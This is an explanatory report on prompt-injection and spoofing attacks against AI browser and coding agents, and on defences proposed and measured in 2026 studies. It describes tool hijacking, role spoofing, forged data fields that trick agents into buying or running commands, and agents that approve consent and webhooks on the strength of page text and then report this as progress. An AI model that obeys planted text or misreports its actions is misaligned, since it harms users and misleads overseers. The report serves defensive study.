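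The stripping rule removes text without trying to understand it. It worked well on return values, which the system can replace with placeholders. It worked less well on descriptions, because the tool's name remains and can be enough to make the agent call the tool. If the system applies the rule widely, the agent also loses information it needs. For example, an agent that receives a placeholder instead of the contents of the basket can't check that the shoes are the right size.

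When the quarantine agent read the tool descriptions, no description attack succeeded in 80 runs, however well the tool's name suited the job. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The runs also used only fixed, known attacks, and an adaptive attacker who knew how the check worked defeated it in 15 of 16 cases.

It isn't entirely clear how the labels and the quarantine agent together produced that zero. Under the stated policy, green tools go straight to the privileged agent, so a malicious tool with a valid credential and a harmless declaration should be labeled green and skip inspection. Yet the quarantine agent must have read the malicious descriptions to stop them. Lee and colleagues say it examines a tool's description at registration, which would explain the result, but then the green label would have little effect at that stage. A browser maker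 who followed the stated policy and skipped inspecting green tools to save time could see much closer to 71 successful attacks than to none.

### Calls made before the check

The quarantine agent recognised the malicious text in all 40 cases but still failed twice on return values. In both runs, the privileged agent had already called the second tool, `vendor_sync`, because the name seemed to fit the job. That tool had a clean description and returned an ordinary status message, so there was nothing for either content check to flag. The checks can stop text that prompts a harmful call, but they don't examine the call itself.

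Lee and colleagues propose a gate that holds back every call until the system has checked all the tool information visible to the agent. In June, Chrome for Developers had similarly advised agent builders to scan the page and its tool descriptions before any tool runs. A gate would ensure that checking comes before any call, but on its own it wouldn't catch a tool with a clean description and a name that merely sounds useful.

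Chrome's guidance adds a critic, a separate model that compares a planned call with the user's request and can stop it. The critic typically doesn't receive the untrusted text that may have misled the main agent, but it does receive the call's arguments and the tool's name, which the attacker wrote. If the shopper asked for shoes, a call to `verify_address` with a delivery address looks like a normal part of the purchase. The critic would do better against a tool that requests more information than it needs, because under the guidance it should also allow personal details only when the tool strictly requires them.

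These checks could interfere with legitimate tasks. Agents completed the task in 56 of 80 runs with the quarantine agent in place and an attack through descriptions, compared with 61 of 80 with no attack and no defence. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.48), but with samples of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a modest gain in completion rate to a loss of about 20 percentage points.

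Undefended agents under attack completed more jobs, 66 of 80. Lee and colleagues attribute the surplus to the checkout job, in which the malicious tool's well-chosen name led agents through more of the purchase. They argue that researchers should use runs with no attack as the baseline when measuring how much a defence reduces job completion, and their results support this. Agents with Phalanx completed ten fewer jobs than undefended agents under attack, but that comparison overstates the loss from Phalanx because part of the difference came from the attacker's help.

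### When the text outlives the tool

Removing a tool doesn't remove the output it has already returned to the agent. Lee and colleagues tested this with a tool on one page that returned instructions to make a bank transfer. The agent then moved to a second page, where it had a different payment to make.

| Condition | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 100% |
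| Attack, no defence | 80% | 95% |
| Attack, with tool removal only | 70% | 80% |
| Attack, with tool removal and the rest of Phalanx | 0% | 100% |

The completion counts show 20 runs per condition, so the fall from 80% to 70% is a difference of two runs and could easily be chance. The instructions were in the conversation history, so the agent could follow them whether or not the tool still existed.

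Completion also fell, from 19 runs to 16, when the browser removed the tool. In the runs that failed, the agent believed a leftover claim about an audit, stopped and asked the user to confirm the invented transfer. That is better than sending the money without asking, but the user sees a request that appears to come from their own agent as part of the task, when the idea came from a tool on an earlier page.

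Phalanx handles this by extending the trust label to the text that a tool returns. When the browser removes the tool, it also invalidates the label on any of that text still in the agent's history. Labels are more likely to work here than against malicious descriptions, because the browser only has to track which tool produced the text and whether that tool still exists, not who wrote the tool. It can record both facts itself.

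It is uncertain how much invalidating the labels contributed, because the condition that reached 0% also included the quarantine agent. Labels are also invalidated only when the browser removes the tool. If a malicious tool had declared itself valid for the whole session, it would stay and its text would keep its label, so stopping the transfer would depend on the quarantine agent.

### Binding a name to an origin

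In the June study, Lee and colleagues tried two simpler defences, and both cut the attackers' success rate to 0%. The defence against tool hijacking recorded each tool's origin at registration and rejected any later tool with the same name from a different origin. The defence against misleading descriptions intercepted calls to tools from third-party origins and limited which arguments those tools could receive. Task completion stayed close to the baseline.

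The first defence requires the attacker and the shop to have different origins, but the attacker in Lee and colleagues' study is a script in the shop's page and shares its origin. The experiment could treat the script as foreign because they simulated the origins in the program that connected the agent to the page, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A browser following its normal rules would attribute both the script's registration and the shop's to the shop.

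The origin rule also runs into trouble when the attacker registers first. Applied to a single registry, it and the August credential would work as follows:

| Where the malicious script runs | Who registers `checkout` first | Effect of the origin rule | Effect of the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the shop's page | The shop | None, because the origins match | Protects the shop's tool |
| In the shop's page | The script | None, because the origins match | Protects the script's tool |
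| In a frame with another origin | The shop | Rejects the script's tool | Protects the shop's tool |
| In a frame with another origin | The script | Rejects the shop's tool | Protects the script's tool |

The rule blocks the impostor only in the third case. In the fourth, the shop registers later and from a different origin, so the rule blocks the shop instead.

This makes the June result for the registration race hard to explain. In that attack the malicious script registers first by definition, yet success fell from 100% to 0%. The test program may have known in advance that `checkout` belonged to the shop, or it may have let the agent call the false tool and then withheld the data. Lee and colleagues report that with the defences on, agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but nothing reached the attacker's server. They don't say which explanation applies to the registration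 race.

In the WebMCP draft, the third and fourth cases wouldn't produce a race. The Web Machine Learning Community Group gives each document its own registry, so the frame's `checkout` and the shop's `checkout` go into separate lists. All the tools in a list share one origin, so the rule would never find a mismatch to reject. The agent may then see two tools called `checkout`, and the draft expects the browser to tell the agent the origin of each. At the March meeting, the standards group left the handling of such duplicate names for later.

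The standards group had met the same limit in February while discussing another proposal. Minutes published by W3C (2026) record Farolino asking how the group could enforce that proposal when all the code in question was first-party script, which same-origin restrictions don't cover. He thought such restrictions made sense for iframes.

The June study also recommends a stronger form of binding that Lee and colleagues didn't build. The browser would give each tool a permanent internal ID tied to its origin, its document or frame, and the source of the script that registered it. The agent would use this ID both to plan a call and to make it. If a script replaced `checkout` between the two steps, the ID would no longer match and the call would fail, even if nobody knew which script was responsible. A false tool already present when the agent first read the list would pass, unless it could be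 identified from its recorded script source.

### Limiting what a tool receives

The second June defence, by contrast, doesn't require the agent to recognise a false tool. Even if the agent is completely deceived and calls the tool, the address isn't sent. Lee and colleagues took this to show that misleading the model and leaking the data are separate problems. The 0% in their results is therefore the rate of leaks, and the agents were often still fooled.

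The defence still has to know which tools belong to third parties. A real `checkout` needs the shopper's address, so a system that withheld addresses from every tool would break the shop. If the system treats the analytics company's tool as the shop's, it will give that tool the address. The June experiment gave the defence this information through simulated origins, as it did for the name rule.

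Some limits could apply to every tool, whoever wrote it. For example, an agent could always withhold browsing history, or ask the shopper before sharing anything the task doesn't obviously require. These limits would reduce what a false `checkout` could collect, but it would still get the address and whatever else a normal purchase involves.

Withholding arguments also doesn't stop a tool from sending text back to the agent, including instructions to call another tool. The June study included no attack of this kind. Lee and colleagues tried one in August, and it succeeded in more than half of the undefended runs.

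## Can the browser tell which script or company is acting on a page?

A browser can usually tell which script is running, because its JavaScript engine keeps track of where each piece of code came from. But the browser doesn't use that information to separate scripts on the same page, and WebMCP doesn't pass it to agents. The capability credential doesn't identify its holder, so agents can't use it to tell which script is acting either.

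### Why a page can't reliably identify its own scripts

Once the analytics script runs with the shop's origin, the address of its file doesn't affect what it may read or change in the page. Sites rely on this whenever they load a code library from another company's server and expect it to work like their own code.

JavaScript offers two ways to identify the running script. The property `document.currentScript` returns the page element that loaded it. A script can also create an error and read the call stack from its text, which lists the functions in progress and the file each came from. The shop could wrap `registerTool` in a function that checks one of these before allowing a registration.

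Lee and colleagues say that any script sharing the page's origin can easily forge both `document.currentScript` and the call stack. They don't report testing this, but ordinary JavaScript features support the claim. A script can redefine `document.currentScript` to return the shop's own script. The property is also empty when code runs later, for example after a click, so a check based on it would have to reject some legitimate registrations or accept anonymous ones. In Chrome, a script can replace the function that formats the call stack. Code that a script builds from a string can also declare its own file name.

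The shop's check would also run in the same page as the attacker's code, with the same privileges. It could run first and keep clean copies of the functions it needs, as the Phalanx prototype did, but the shop would then have to make sure the check loads first on every page.

### Script identity and declared trust

Lee and colleagues therefore ask for two additions to WebMCP. The browser would identify the script that registers a tool, using what it learns when it compiles the code. Each site would also declare which scripts it trusts, because the browser can't infer trust from a page loading a script. The shop loaded the analytics script to count visits, and probably never considered whether that script should handle payments.

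They compare the declaration to a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources from which the browser may load a site's scripts. That policy controls whether a script runs at all. Once the analytics company is on the list, its script has the same powers in the page as the shop's code. The new declaration could cover something narrower, such as the right to register tools.

Suppose the shop declares that only scripts from its own server may register tools. When the analytics script tries to register `checkout` or `verify_address`, the browser compares the script's address with the declaration and refuses. The name `checkout` therefore stays free for the shop. Together, the two additions would stop both attacks, which the credential alone can't do.

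Both additions are still untested, and each would probably leave gaps.

Browsers usually identify a script by the address of its file. If the shop's developers bundle the analytics code and their own code into one file, as build tools commonly do, the browser treats the result as a single script from the shop. If the shop lets a chatbot company register tools and an attacker later takes over that company's server, the declaration still allows the altered code. Adding a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, would block the altered code, but also every legitimate update until the shop approved it.

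Sites may not write these declarations, either. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) notes that sites have adopted Content Security Policy slowly and incompletely, and argues that agents should not depend on sites for such information. According to counts Iqbal cites, 92% of pages include third parties, and the median site among the top thousand has 66. A full list of trusted companies would be hard to maintain at that scale. A list of companies trusted to register tools should be much shorter, since a visit counter, for example, has no reason to register one. It could also be strict from the start, because few sites have WebMCP tools that a strict rule would break.

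### How GENTREE records who wrote each element

In Iqbal's approach, the agent's own software works out authorship while the page loads. It produces GENTREE, a record of every element on the page, such as a button, link or text field. For each element, GENTREE lists the script that created it, the parties that changed it and what the element can do.

GENTREE runs on an ordinary copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Before a page loads, GENTREE uses the browser's debugging interface to insert a script that runs before the page's own scripts. This script wraps the functions that pages use to create, insert and change elements. When the analytics script calls one of these functions to add a button, the wrapper reads the call stack, finds the nearest script below itself and adds that script to the button's record.

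The record identifies a script by its address, a hash of its contents and its party. Iqbal defines a party by its registrable domain, the part of a web address that an organisation registers, so `www.shop.example` and `static.shop.example` count as one party.

Some code has no address because another script built it from a string or inserted it directly into the page. GENTREE gives this code an artificial address that leads back to the script that created it, and removes any address the code declared for itself. If GENTREE still can't find the responsible script, it treats the change as untrusted.

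The wrapper depends on the same call stack that Lee and colleagues distrust. GENTREE reads the stack from a script that runs first and removes one way of forging it, but Iqbal assumes that page scripts don't tamper with or evade the instrumentation. His measurements therefore indicate what a browser could record on ordinary pages, but they don't cover scripts that try to hide.

Moving the wrappers into the browser itself would remove that assumption. Iqbal cites two earlier systems as evidence that this is practical. AdGraph, which recorded how scripts build pages so that it could block adverts, slowed page loading only slightly. VisibleV8 monitors scripts from inside the browser, and its developers maintained their changes across ten versions of Chrome.

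### What GENTREE found on 1,270 pages

Iqbal sampled 1,386 websites in 15 categories from the 50,000 most popular and visited their landing pages in September 2026. After he excluded pages that failed to load, stalled or blocked the crawler, 1,270 remained.

He compared GENTREE with the browser's standard attribution, which treats an element as third-party only if it is in a third party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from a third party. On average, standard attribution assigned 10% of a page's elements to third parties and GENTREE assigned 22.7%. Standard attribution missed at least one third-party element on 1,095 pages (86%), and it missed 58.7% of third-party elements across the whole crawl. The 95 shopping sites were close to the average, at 8.3% under standard attribution and 22.3% under GENTREE.

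Many of the missed elements were ones that an agent might use:

| What the element can do | Third-party elements found | Share missed by standard attribution | Pages with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a click | 206,514 | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| Lead to another page | 176,996 | 75.6% | 65.0% |
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% | 41.4% |

GENTREE's third-party count includes some elements that the site wrote itself. GENTREE counts a button as third-party if a third-party script changes its text or attaches a function that runs on a click. Analytics scripts often attach such functions to count clicks, so the shop's real checkout button could be counted as third-party. On average, these altered elements made up 10.3% of a page's third-party elements, while elements that third-party scripts had created inside the site's own document made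 up 36.4%. Excluding the altered elements would therefore leave most of the gap.

Landing pages are also a limited sample for this purpose. Agents spend money on basket and payment pages, usually after a login, and those pages may have a different mix of scripts.

### Errors and costs

GENTREE attributed all 24 of Iqbal's constructed test cases correctly. On the real pages, it couldn't identify the script behind 1.58% of the elements that scripts had created or changed. There is no independent list of who wrote the other elements, so its accuracy on real pages is unknown.

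GENTREE makes some errors because it uses domains to stand for companies. It treats `samsclubimages.com` as a third party, even though Sam's Club keeps files there. The opposite error would help an attacker more. If the shop served a copy of the analytics script from its own domain, GENTREE would record everything the script did as the shop's actions.

GENTREE also trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver. The planted review with the instruction to add a gift card would count as the shop's text if the shop's server supplied it with the page. Iqbal describes a similar problem on an insurance comparison site whose own script fetches and displays text from insurers. He suggests tainting any script that has received third-party data, but he hasn't built this. GENTREE doesn't yet cover content from browser extensions, shadow roots (sealed-off parts of a page that some components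 use) or messages between frames.

Iqbal built GENTREE for INTACT, an agent design that asks the user before it acts on any third-party element. Across 1,091 ordinary tasks, INTACT's plans would have led to a request on 112. In 58 of these, the third party was a consent manager, which runs cookie dialogs. In 22, the site's own second domain was wrongly treated as a third party. The other 32 involved embedded services such as video players and calendars. A user could probably tolerate that many requests, although the 22 mistakes might lead people to click through them.

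The time and cost figures that Iqbal reports are for INTACT's planner, which shows the model one page element at a time. The median task took 83 seconds to plan, compared with 2.5 seconds for a planner that reads the whole page in one call. It also cost about twice as much. An agent could use GENTREE's records without planning this way, so these figures don't measure the overhead of recording authorship in a browser.

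### From page elements to tools

GENTREE doesn't wrap `registerTool`, so it has no record of who registered a JavaScript tool. It should already capture part of this information for tools made from HTML forms, since it records who created a form and who set its attributes. Extending it to JavaScript tools looks straightforward, because a wrapper could read the call stack at registration, as GENTREE already does when a script adds a button.

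Recording only the nearest script could still be misleading. If the shop's code includes a helper function that registers tools, the analytics script can call the helper, and the nearest script on the stack will be the shop's. Recording the whole stack would reveal the analytics script further down, but it would also include many harmless scripts, such as a library that schedules the shop's own code.

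Even if the browser knows who registered a tool, it may not know whose code runs when the agent calls it. The shop's real `checkout` may use other functions on the page to send the order. If the analytics script has replaced one of those functions, it can send the address in the order to the analytics company, even though the tool's record correctly names the shop. The browser would have to track whose code is running throughout the call, and decide what to do when the shop's tool calls someone else's code.

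Iqbal leaves this attacker out of his threat model. He considers only attacks that need the agent, and reasons that a script in the site's main page can already read the page and act on it. His reasoning is less convincing for tools, because the agent may know things about the shopper that the page doesn't contain.

### What WebMCP's own controls cover

WebMCP's existing controls apply to documents and origins. In August, Chrome for Developers (2026) listed origin isolation as a requirement. A page couldn't use WebMCP if it had enabled `document.domain`, an old feature that lets pages on related subdomains opt in to sharing an origin. The rule kept the page's origin stable for as long as its tools existed. The 7 October revision of Chrome for Developers (2026) no longer mentioned it. With or without this requirement, the shop's code and the analytics script have the same origin.

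The `tools` permissions policy determines which documents may register tools. In the draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, the browser checks the policy whenever a script calls `registerTool`, and returns an error if the document lacks permission. A page can grant permission to an embedded frame from another origin by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame. Because the check applies to a whole document, the shop can't use it to let its own script register tools while blocking another script on the same page.

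The `exposedTo` setting lists the other origins that may see a tool. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to share a tool, even a read-only one, only with sites they would give the data to directly, since a tool such as `getFavoriteProducts` reveals something about the user. The draft's visibility test first checks whether the two origins match and makes the tool visible if they do, so the analytics script always passes because it shares the page's origin.

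This setting doesn't hide tools from the browser's own agent, either. At the standards group's April meeting, Johann Hofmann argued for hiding an embedded page's tools from the agent by default. He worried that a hostile site could embed a bank's page and use prompt injection to steer the agent towards the bank's transfer tools. Dominic Farolino replied that an attacker who could trick the user would have the same opportunity. Yoav Weiss suggested exposing tools to agents but not to other origins, and Chrome now does this by default.

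According to W3C, the April discussion began with an issue Weiss had titled "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context", meaning third-party scripts in the main page. Neither `exposedTo` nor the permissions policy restricts those scripts.

Under the draft, browsers are expected to give the agent relevant security information, including a tool's origin "among other things", so that the model has "an idea of the different parties at play". The draft would allow a browser maker to also identify the script that registered the tool, without changing how pages register tools.

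### Moving third-party code into a frame

If the shop moved the analytics code into a frame served from the analytics company's domain, WebMCP's controls would apply to it. The code could no longer read the basket or take over the shop's `checkout`.

It would also be less useful, since a script in such a frame can't watch clicks on the surrounding page unless the shop's code reports them. On 836 of the 1,270 pages in the crawl, Iqbal found third-party scripts changing elements that belonged to the site, which they couldn't do from a frame with another origin. Frames are better suited to self-contained services such as payment forms, which sites often embed that way already.

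Text in a frame can still reach the agent. Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 pages and tested a planner that reads the whole page at once. Some of the attacks were notes containing an instruction to click one of the site's own links or buttons. The planner followed these notes in 78.3% of runs when they were in a third party's frame and in 75.3% when they were in the main page. Iqbal had told the model to follow injected instructions, so these figures don't measure how often a normal agent would do so. They do suggest that a frame does nothing to protect an agent that reads the whole page at once.

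Chrome's agent hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, according to Iqbal. This should help with adverts, but the agent needs to see the payment frame when a shopper pays. In one of his examples, the payment provider isn't allowed to read the basket, so it adds an off-screen text field with a hint to enter the item names. The planner that reads the whole page types them in.

### A same-origin policy for the agent

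In the payment example, the agent moves data between origins in a way that the same-origin policy would block for a script. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the policy to the agent.

When the agent reads data from a page, the SOPGuard system labels the data with that page's origin. If the agent summarises or rewrites the data, the label carries over to the new text. Before the agent writes data into a page, SOPGuard compares the data's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and prompts the user.

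Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six language models on tasks involving a source page with private information and a second page from another origin. Some of the transfers of private data they found between origins needed no attacker. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that embeds another site's page, and the agent might write the embedded site's private data into a text box on the outer page. Every browser had a non-trivial rate of such violations. Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, reduced the rate on their benchmark to zero and made tasks take about 2% to 6% longer.

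SOPGuard should catch the request for the basket's contents, because the item names carry the shop's label and the text field belongs to the payment provider. It could also limit what a false `checkout` collects if the browser treats a tool's arguments as data written to the page. The labels would then differ if the agent tried to pass the tool something it had read on another site, and the user would get a warning.

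If the agent read the shopper's address on the shop's account page, the address carries the shop's label. The false `checkout` is registered on a page with the same origin, so SOPGuard finds a match and lets the call proceed. The analytics company's function then sends the address to its own server in an ordinary network request that doesn't involve the agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a script injected into a page runs under that page's origin, but they treat this as a separate problem.

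The browser might close this gap by labelling the receiving end of a tool call with the party whose script registered the tool. The label on the shop's data would then no longer match the label on the analytics company's `checkout`, and the agent would have to ask before sending the address. This comparison would be only as reliable as the browser's record of who registered the tool.

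## How can words or clicks that were not the user's be taken for the user's?

Even if a browser recorded who wrote every tool, the model would still have to work out which instructions came from the shopper, because the shopper's request, the shop's page and the output of each tool all reach it as one sequence of text. Clicks raise a similar problem for websites and browser extensions. A consent page treats a press of its approval button as the account holder's decision, and an extension may treat a click on a web page as its user's command.

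### How a model tells one speaker from another

Before a language model reads a conversation, the software running the model converts the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text. A set of formatting rules called the chat template marks the start and end of each message with special tokens and labels it with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. Only the template can insert special tokens. If a product review contains the characters that spell a special token, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens, so the review can't really end the message it appears in and start a new one.

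The model could therefore find the role of any text by going back to the last special token that opened a message and reading the role beside it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to do this.

Developers train models to rank roles, so that a user's instruction outweighs one in a tool's output. Role spoofing exploits this ranking by making part of a web page look like a message from the user, rather than trying to persuade the model to obey the page. In the shop, a review could imitate the marks that end a tool result and begin a user's turn, then ask for a gift card in the tone of a shopper. A model that followed the simple rule would ignore the imitation.

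### The role-spoofing experiments

Edelman and colleagues first used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents handle email, calendars and files, and some of the text they read comes from an attacker. A model might refuse some attacker tasks, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger, no matter who asked, so the researchers measured how often each model did a task when the user asked directly and how often it did so when the request was in a forged user message inside a tool result. They used more than one hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks for each model.

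| Model | Forged rate as a share of direct rate | Did the task when a tool result forged the request | Did the task when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

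A share near 100% means the model obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one. Opus 5's figure above 100% is within the margin of error.

Edelman and colleagues' setting favoured the attacker because they turned off AgentDojo's default escaping of tool results. Escaping alters quotation marks and similar characters so that software reads them as plain text. With the default escaping on, the attack on GPT-5.4 still succeeded about 87% as often as a direct request, but it didn't work on Opus 5. When they changed the tool output from YAML to JSON, two common formats for structured data, and escaped the attack's quotation marks and line breaks, it succeeded about 83% as often as a direct request on GPT-5.4 and 84% as often on Opus 5, so the format had apparently protected Opus 5 in the earlier test.

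They also built a simpler test in which the user's task and the attacker's task came from the same pool of everyday jobs, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or forwarding an email, so a refusal on moral grounds was unlikely. The attack succeeded in more than 95% of runs on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded in 72.5%.

Neither test used a browser agent on live pages. Browser agents usually rewrite a page before the model sees it, which may remove some of the imitation marks, so these rates don't apply directly to any particular product. The tests do show that models don't reliably use the special tokens, even though nothing in a tool result can forge them.

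### Which cues models use instead

To find out which cues models rely on, Edelman and colleagues asked them whether a snippet had come from a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so the style of the text pointed to the wrong speaker but there were no imitation marks. In the other, they filled the messages with random internet text, which gave no hint of the speaker, and added imitation marks. Misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation marks did. GPT-5.4 tended to be fooled more by style than by imitation marks. A well-made attack combines both cues, which probably explains why it works on so many models.

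Ordinary training doesn't correct this because the cues agree in ordinary conversations, where text that sounds like a user's comes from the user and anything that looks like a message boundary is one. In Edelman and colleagues' two-layer construction, a single parameter determines whether the model trusts imitation marks. Changing it makes no difference to the model's output on conversations without imitation marks, so no amount of training on such conversations could favour the safe setting.

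Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model vulnerable to the other. Training a small model on artificial conversations to resist misleading style made it rely on structure, including false structure. Both kinds of attack completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, before it was trained against them. Training against misleading style raised its accuracy on a few imitation-mark attacks, but only to 36.2%, and gave no protection against imitations of Qwen's own format. Training against imitation marks gave no protection against misleading style. A developer's report that a model resists planted instructions may therefore hold only for the cues that the test attacks imitated.

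### Asking the model, or reading its activations

The software that runs the model records the true role of every message, so it could detect spoofing by checking which role the model has assigned to each one. Edelman and colleagues began by asking the model who had sent each part of the conversation. At first, the model named the wrong sender for part of a tool result exactly when that part was an injection that had fooled it.

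However, the attacker can tell the model how to answer such questions. When Edelman and colleagues added an instruction like this to their injections, the injections still fooled both models tested, but the models' answers usually did not reveal this. Gemma 4 31B named the wrong sender for almost none of the injected passages, and Qwen3.5-27B for only 25%.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally for each token to estimate whether the model is treating that token as tool output. If the model treats part of a tool result as something else, the software can raise an alarm without asking the model anything. They trained the best probes on attack-free conversations made of random tokens. These probes separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly, even where the model's own answers were unreliable. With false alarms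 limited to at most 1% of clean cases, they also caught more attacks than probes trained on examples of injections.

In the shop, this kind of probe should catch a review that the model has mistaken for the shopper's message. It would miss a review that openly addresses AI agents and persuades the model to obey, since the model would correctly treat it as tool output. It would also miss a review that the model mistook for the shop's own notice, because both are page text and have the same role. Running the probe requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means that only the company hosting the model can run it.

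### When the forged text is a fact

An attacker can also leave the user's instruction unchanged and forge the facts the agent uses to carry it out. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

They divide the model's input into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. Trusted data comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address that an email service attaches to a message. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can write, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds text A to the untrusted part. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, a successful planted instruction has this effect:

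LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

The model responds almost as if the attacker's text were among its instructions. With agent data injection, it responds almost as if the text were among the trusted facts:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Suppose the shopper asks for a summary of the shoe reviews. The agent's software turns the page into a numbered list of elements, and the model chooses what to click by giving an element's number. A review can contain text that looks like another entry in the list, a button for reading more reviews, with the number that belongs to the real "Buy now" button. When the model gives that number to open more reviews, the software clicks "Buy now" and buys the shoes. The agent is still working on the summary the shopper asked for, so it has attributed that instruction correctly, but it has mistaken the reviewer's text for output from the software that lists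 the page's elements.

Choi and colleagues made this attack work on Anthropic's browser extension Claude in Chrome (also known as Claude for Chrome), Google's coding tool Antigravity, which can browse, and the open-source browser agent Nanobrowser. All three assigned page elements sequential numbers, so an attacker could predict a button's number. The attack failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random identifier.

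Choi and colleagues demonstrated other forgeries on coding agents. In one, a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub included text that looked like a separate comment by a project maintainer. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so the agent ran the command in the fake comment. In another, the description of a proposed code change included a fake record of the agent checking the code. The agent concluded that it had already seen the code and accepted the malicious change. The researchers expect shopping agents to be vulnerable to the same trick, for example through an invented price comparison.

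### How well agent data injection works

In tests on six models from late 2025, forged fields in JSON data misled the model in 31% to 43% of cases. Success rates for attacks using web page elements varied much more: 100% on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, 93% on Gemini 3 Flash, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 33% on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The web percentages are consistent with only 15 cases per model, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that every model failed in some cases.

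A forgery can work without matching the real format exactly. On GPT-5.2, an attack that used dollar signs in place of JSON's quotation marks succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the standard version. An ordinary program would reject the dollar signs, but the model infers the structure from the text's general appearance. Escaping therefore gives less protection here than in conventional software.

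Choi and colleagues then tested a complete agent based on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo. With no added defence, 935 existing attacks that used planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while 108 attacks that used forged facts succeeded 49.1% of the time. Edelman and colleagues got the newer GPT-5.4 to obey forged users in a version of the same environment, using attacks built around imitating the user's role, so the 0.2% shouldn't be read as immunity to forged instructions in general.

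Defences designed for planted instructions did little. A filter detected 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the forged facts. A second model checked whether the agent's actions suited the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 forgeries through, as expected when the agent is still doing what the user asked. It referred the other 14 to a human, but identified the real problem in only one of them.

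Other defences did better, at different costs:

| Defence | Forged-fact attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Policies limiting each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

Random labels worked best where the attacker had to forge one particular field. They failed when the agent processed a whole list, such as when adding up every transaction, because the agent included the forged entry despite its wrong label. For web page elements, random identifiers reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all six models. The rate rose to between 60% and 100% when the attacker guessed the identifier correctly, so the protection depends on keeping the identifier secret.

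Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged Choi and colleagues' reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Chrome for Developers advises sites that use WebMCP to set an `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return reviews or other outside text. The hint covers everything the tool returns, so it would warn the agent that a list of reviews may contain hostile text, but it wouldn't show which reviewers' names came from the shop's database and which came from inside a review.

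### When the agent gives the approval

A site may try to prevent unwanted actions by asking for the user's approval, but a browser agent can click the approval button too. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured how easily text on a page can get an agent to do this. Hossen modeled the consent page on OAuth, the standard that lets people give another company's application access to their accounts.

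The agent's task was to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. In the attack version, the page contained a two-sentence note that presented a linked access review as a required first step. The link led to a consent page on a different origin, where an outside application requested access to the user's workspace. The identifier for the requested access included the word "privileged". The note looked like routine workflow text and didn't tell the agent to disregard its task.

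A second scenario involved a webhook, an address to which a service sends notices about an account. The user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks listed on a page, and the page supplied an attacker's address for the account's billing events. The user had delegated the setup but had never chosen that address.

Hossen ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in an open-source browser framework. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs with a malicious note, approving consent in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, they sent no request for either action. In their final answers, the agents reported the approval as progress on the task.

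The 73 out of 73 result applies to notes that were direct and easy to see. On an earlier version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 0 of 10 on GPT-5.4.

### Why the service records the user's consent

The approval came from the service's own consent form, in a browser session that the service treated as the user's. A service would therefore record that the account holder had approved the application. The form's button is meant to distinguish the account holder's decision from other people's requests, but the record would not show that a stranger's note had led to the click.

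Existing web protections don't help, because the agent uses the page as intended. In cross-site request forgery, another page makes the browser send an unwanted request. Sites defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form, but the agent's request did come from that form. In clickjacking, an attacker hides a real button beneath something else. Sites defend against this by preventing other sites from embedding their pages, which has no effect here because the agent opened the consent page directly.

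Hossen's test service didn't require a password or other confirmation at the moment of approval. Services that rely on an already open session work the same way, but others require a fresh login or an administrator's approval before granting sensitive access. He didn't test those checks, which might well have interrupted the attack.

### Moving the check out of the prompt

Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted, but the attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. On the earlier version of the pages, where addresses, wording and markup made the parties' roles more obvious, the same instruction reduced the attack's success rate to 1 in 10. A developer who tested only on the earlier pages would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

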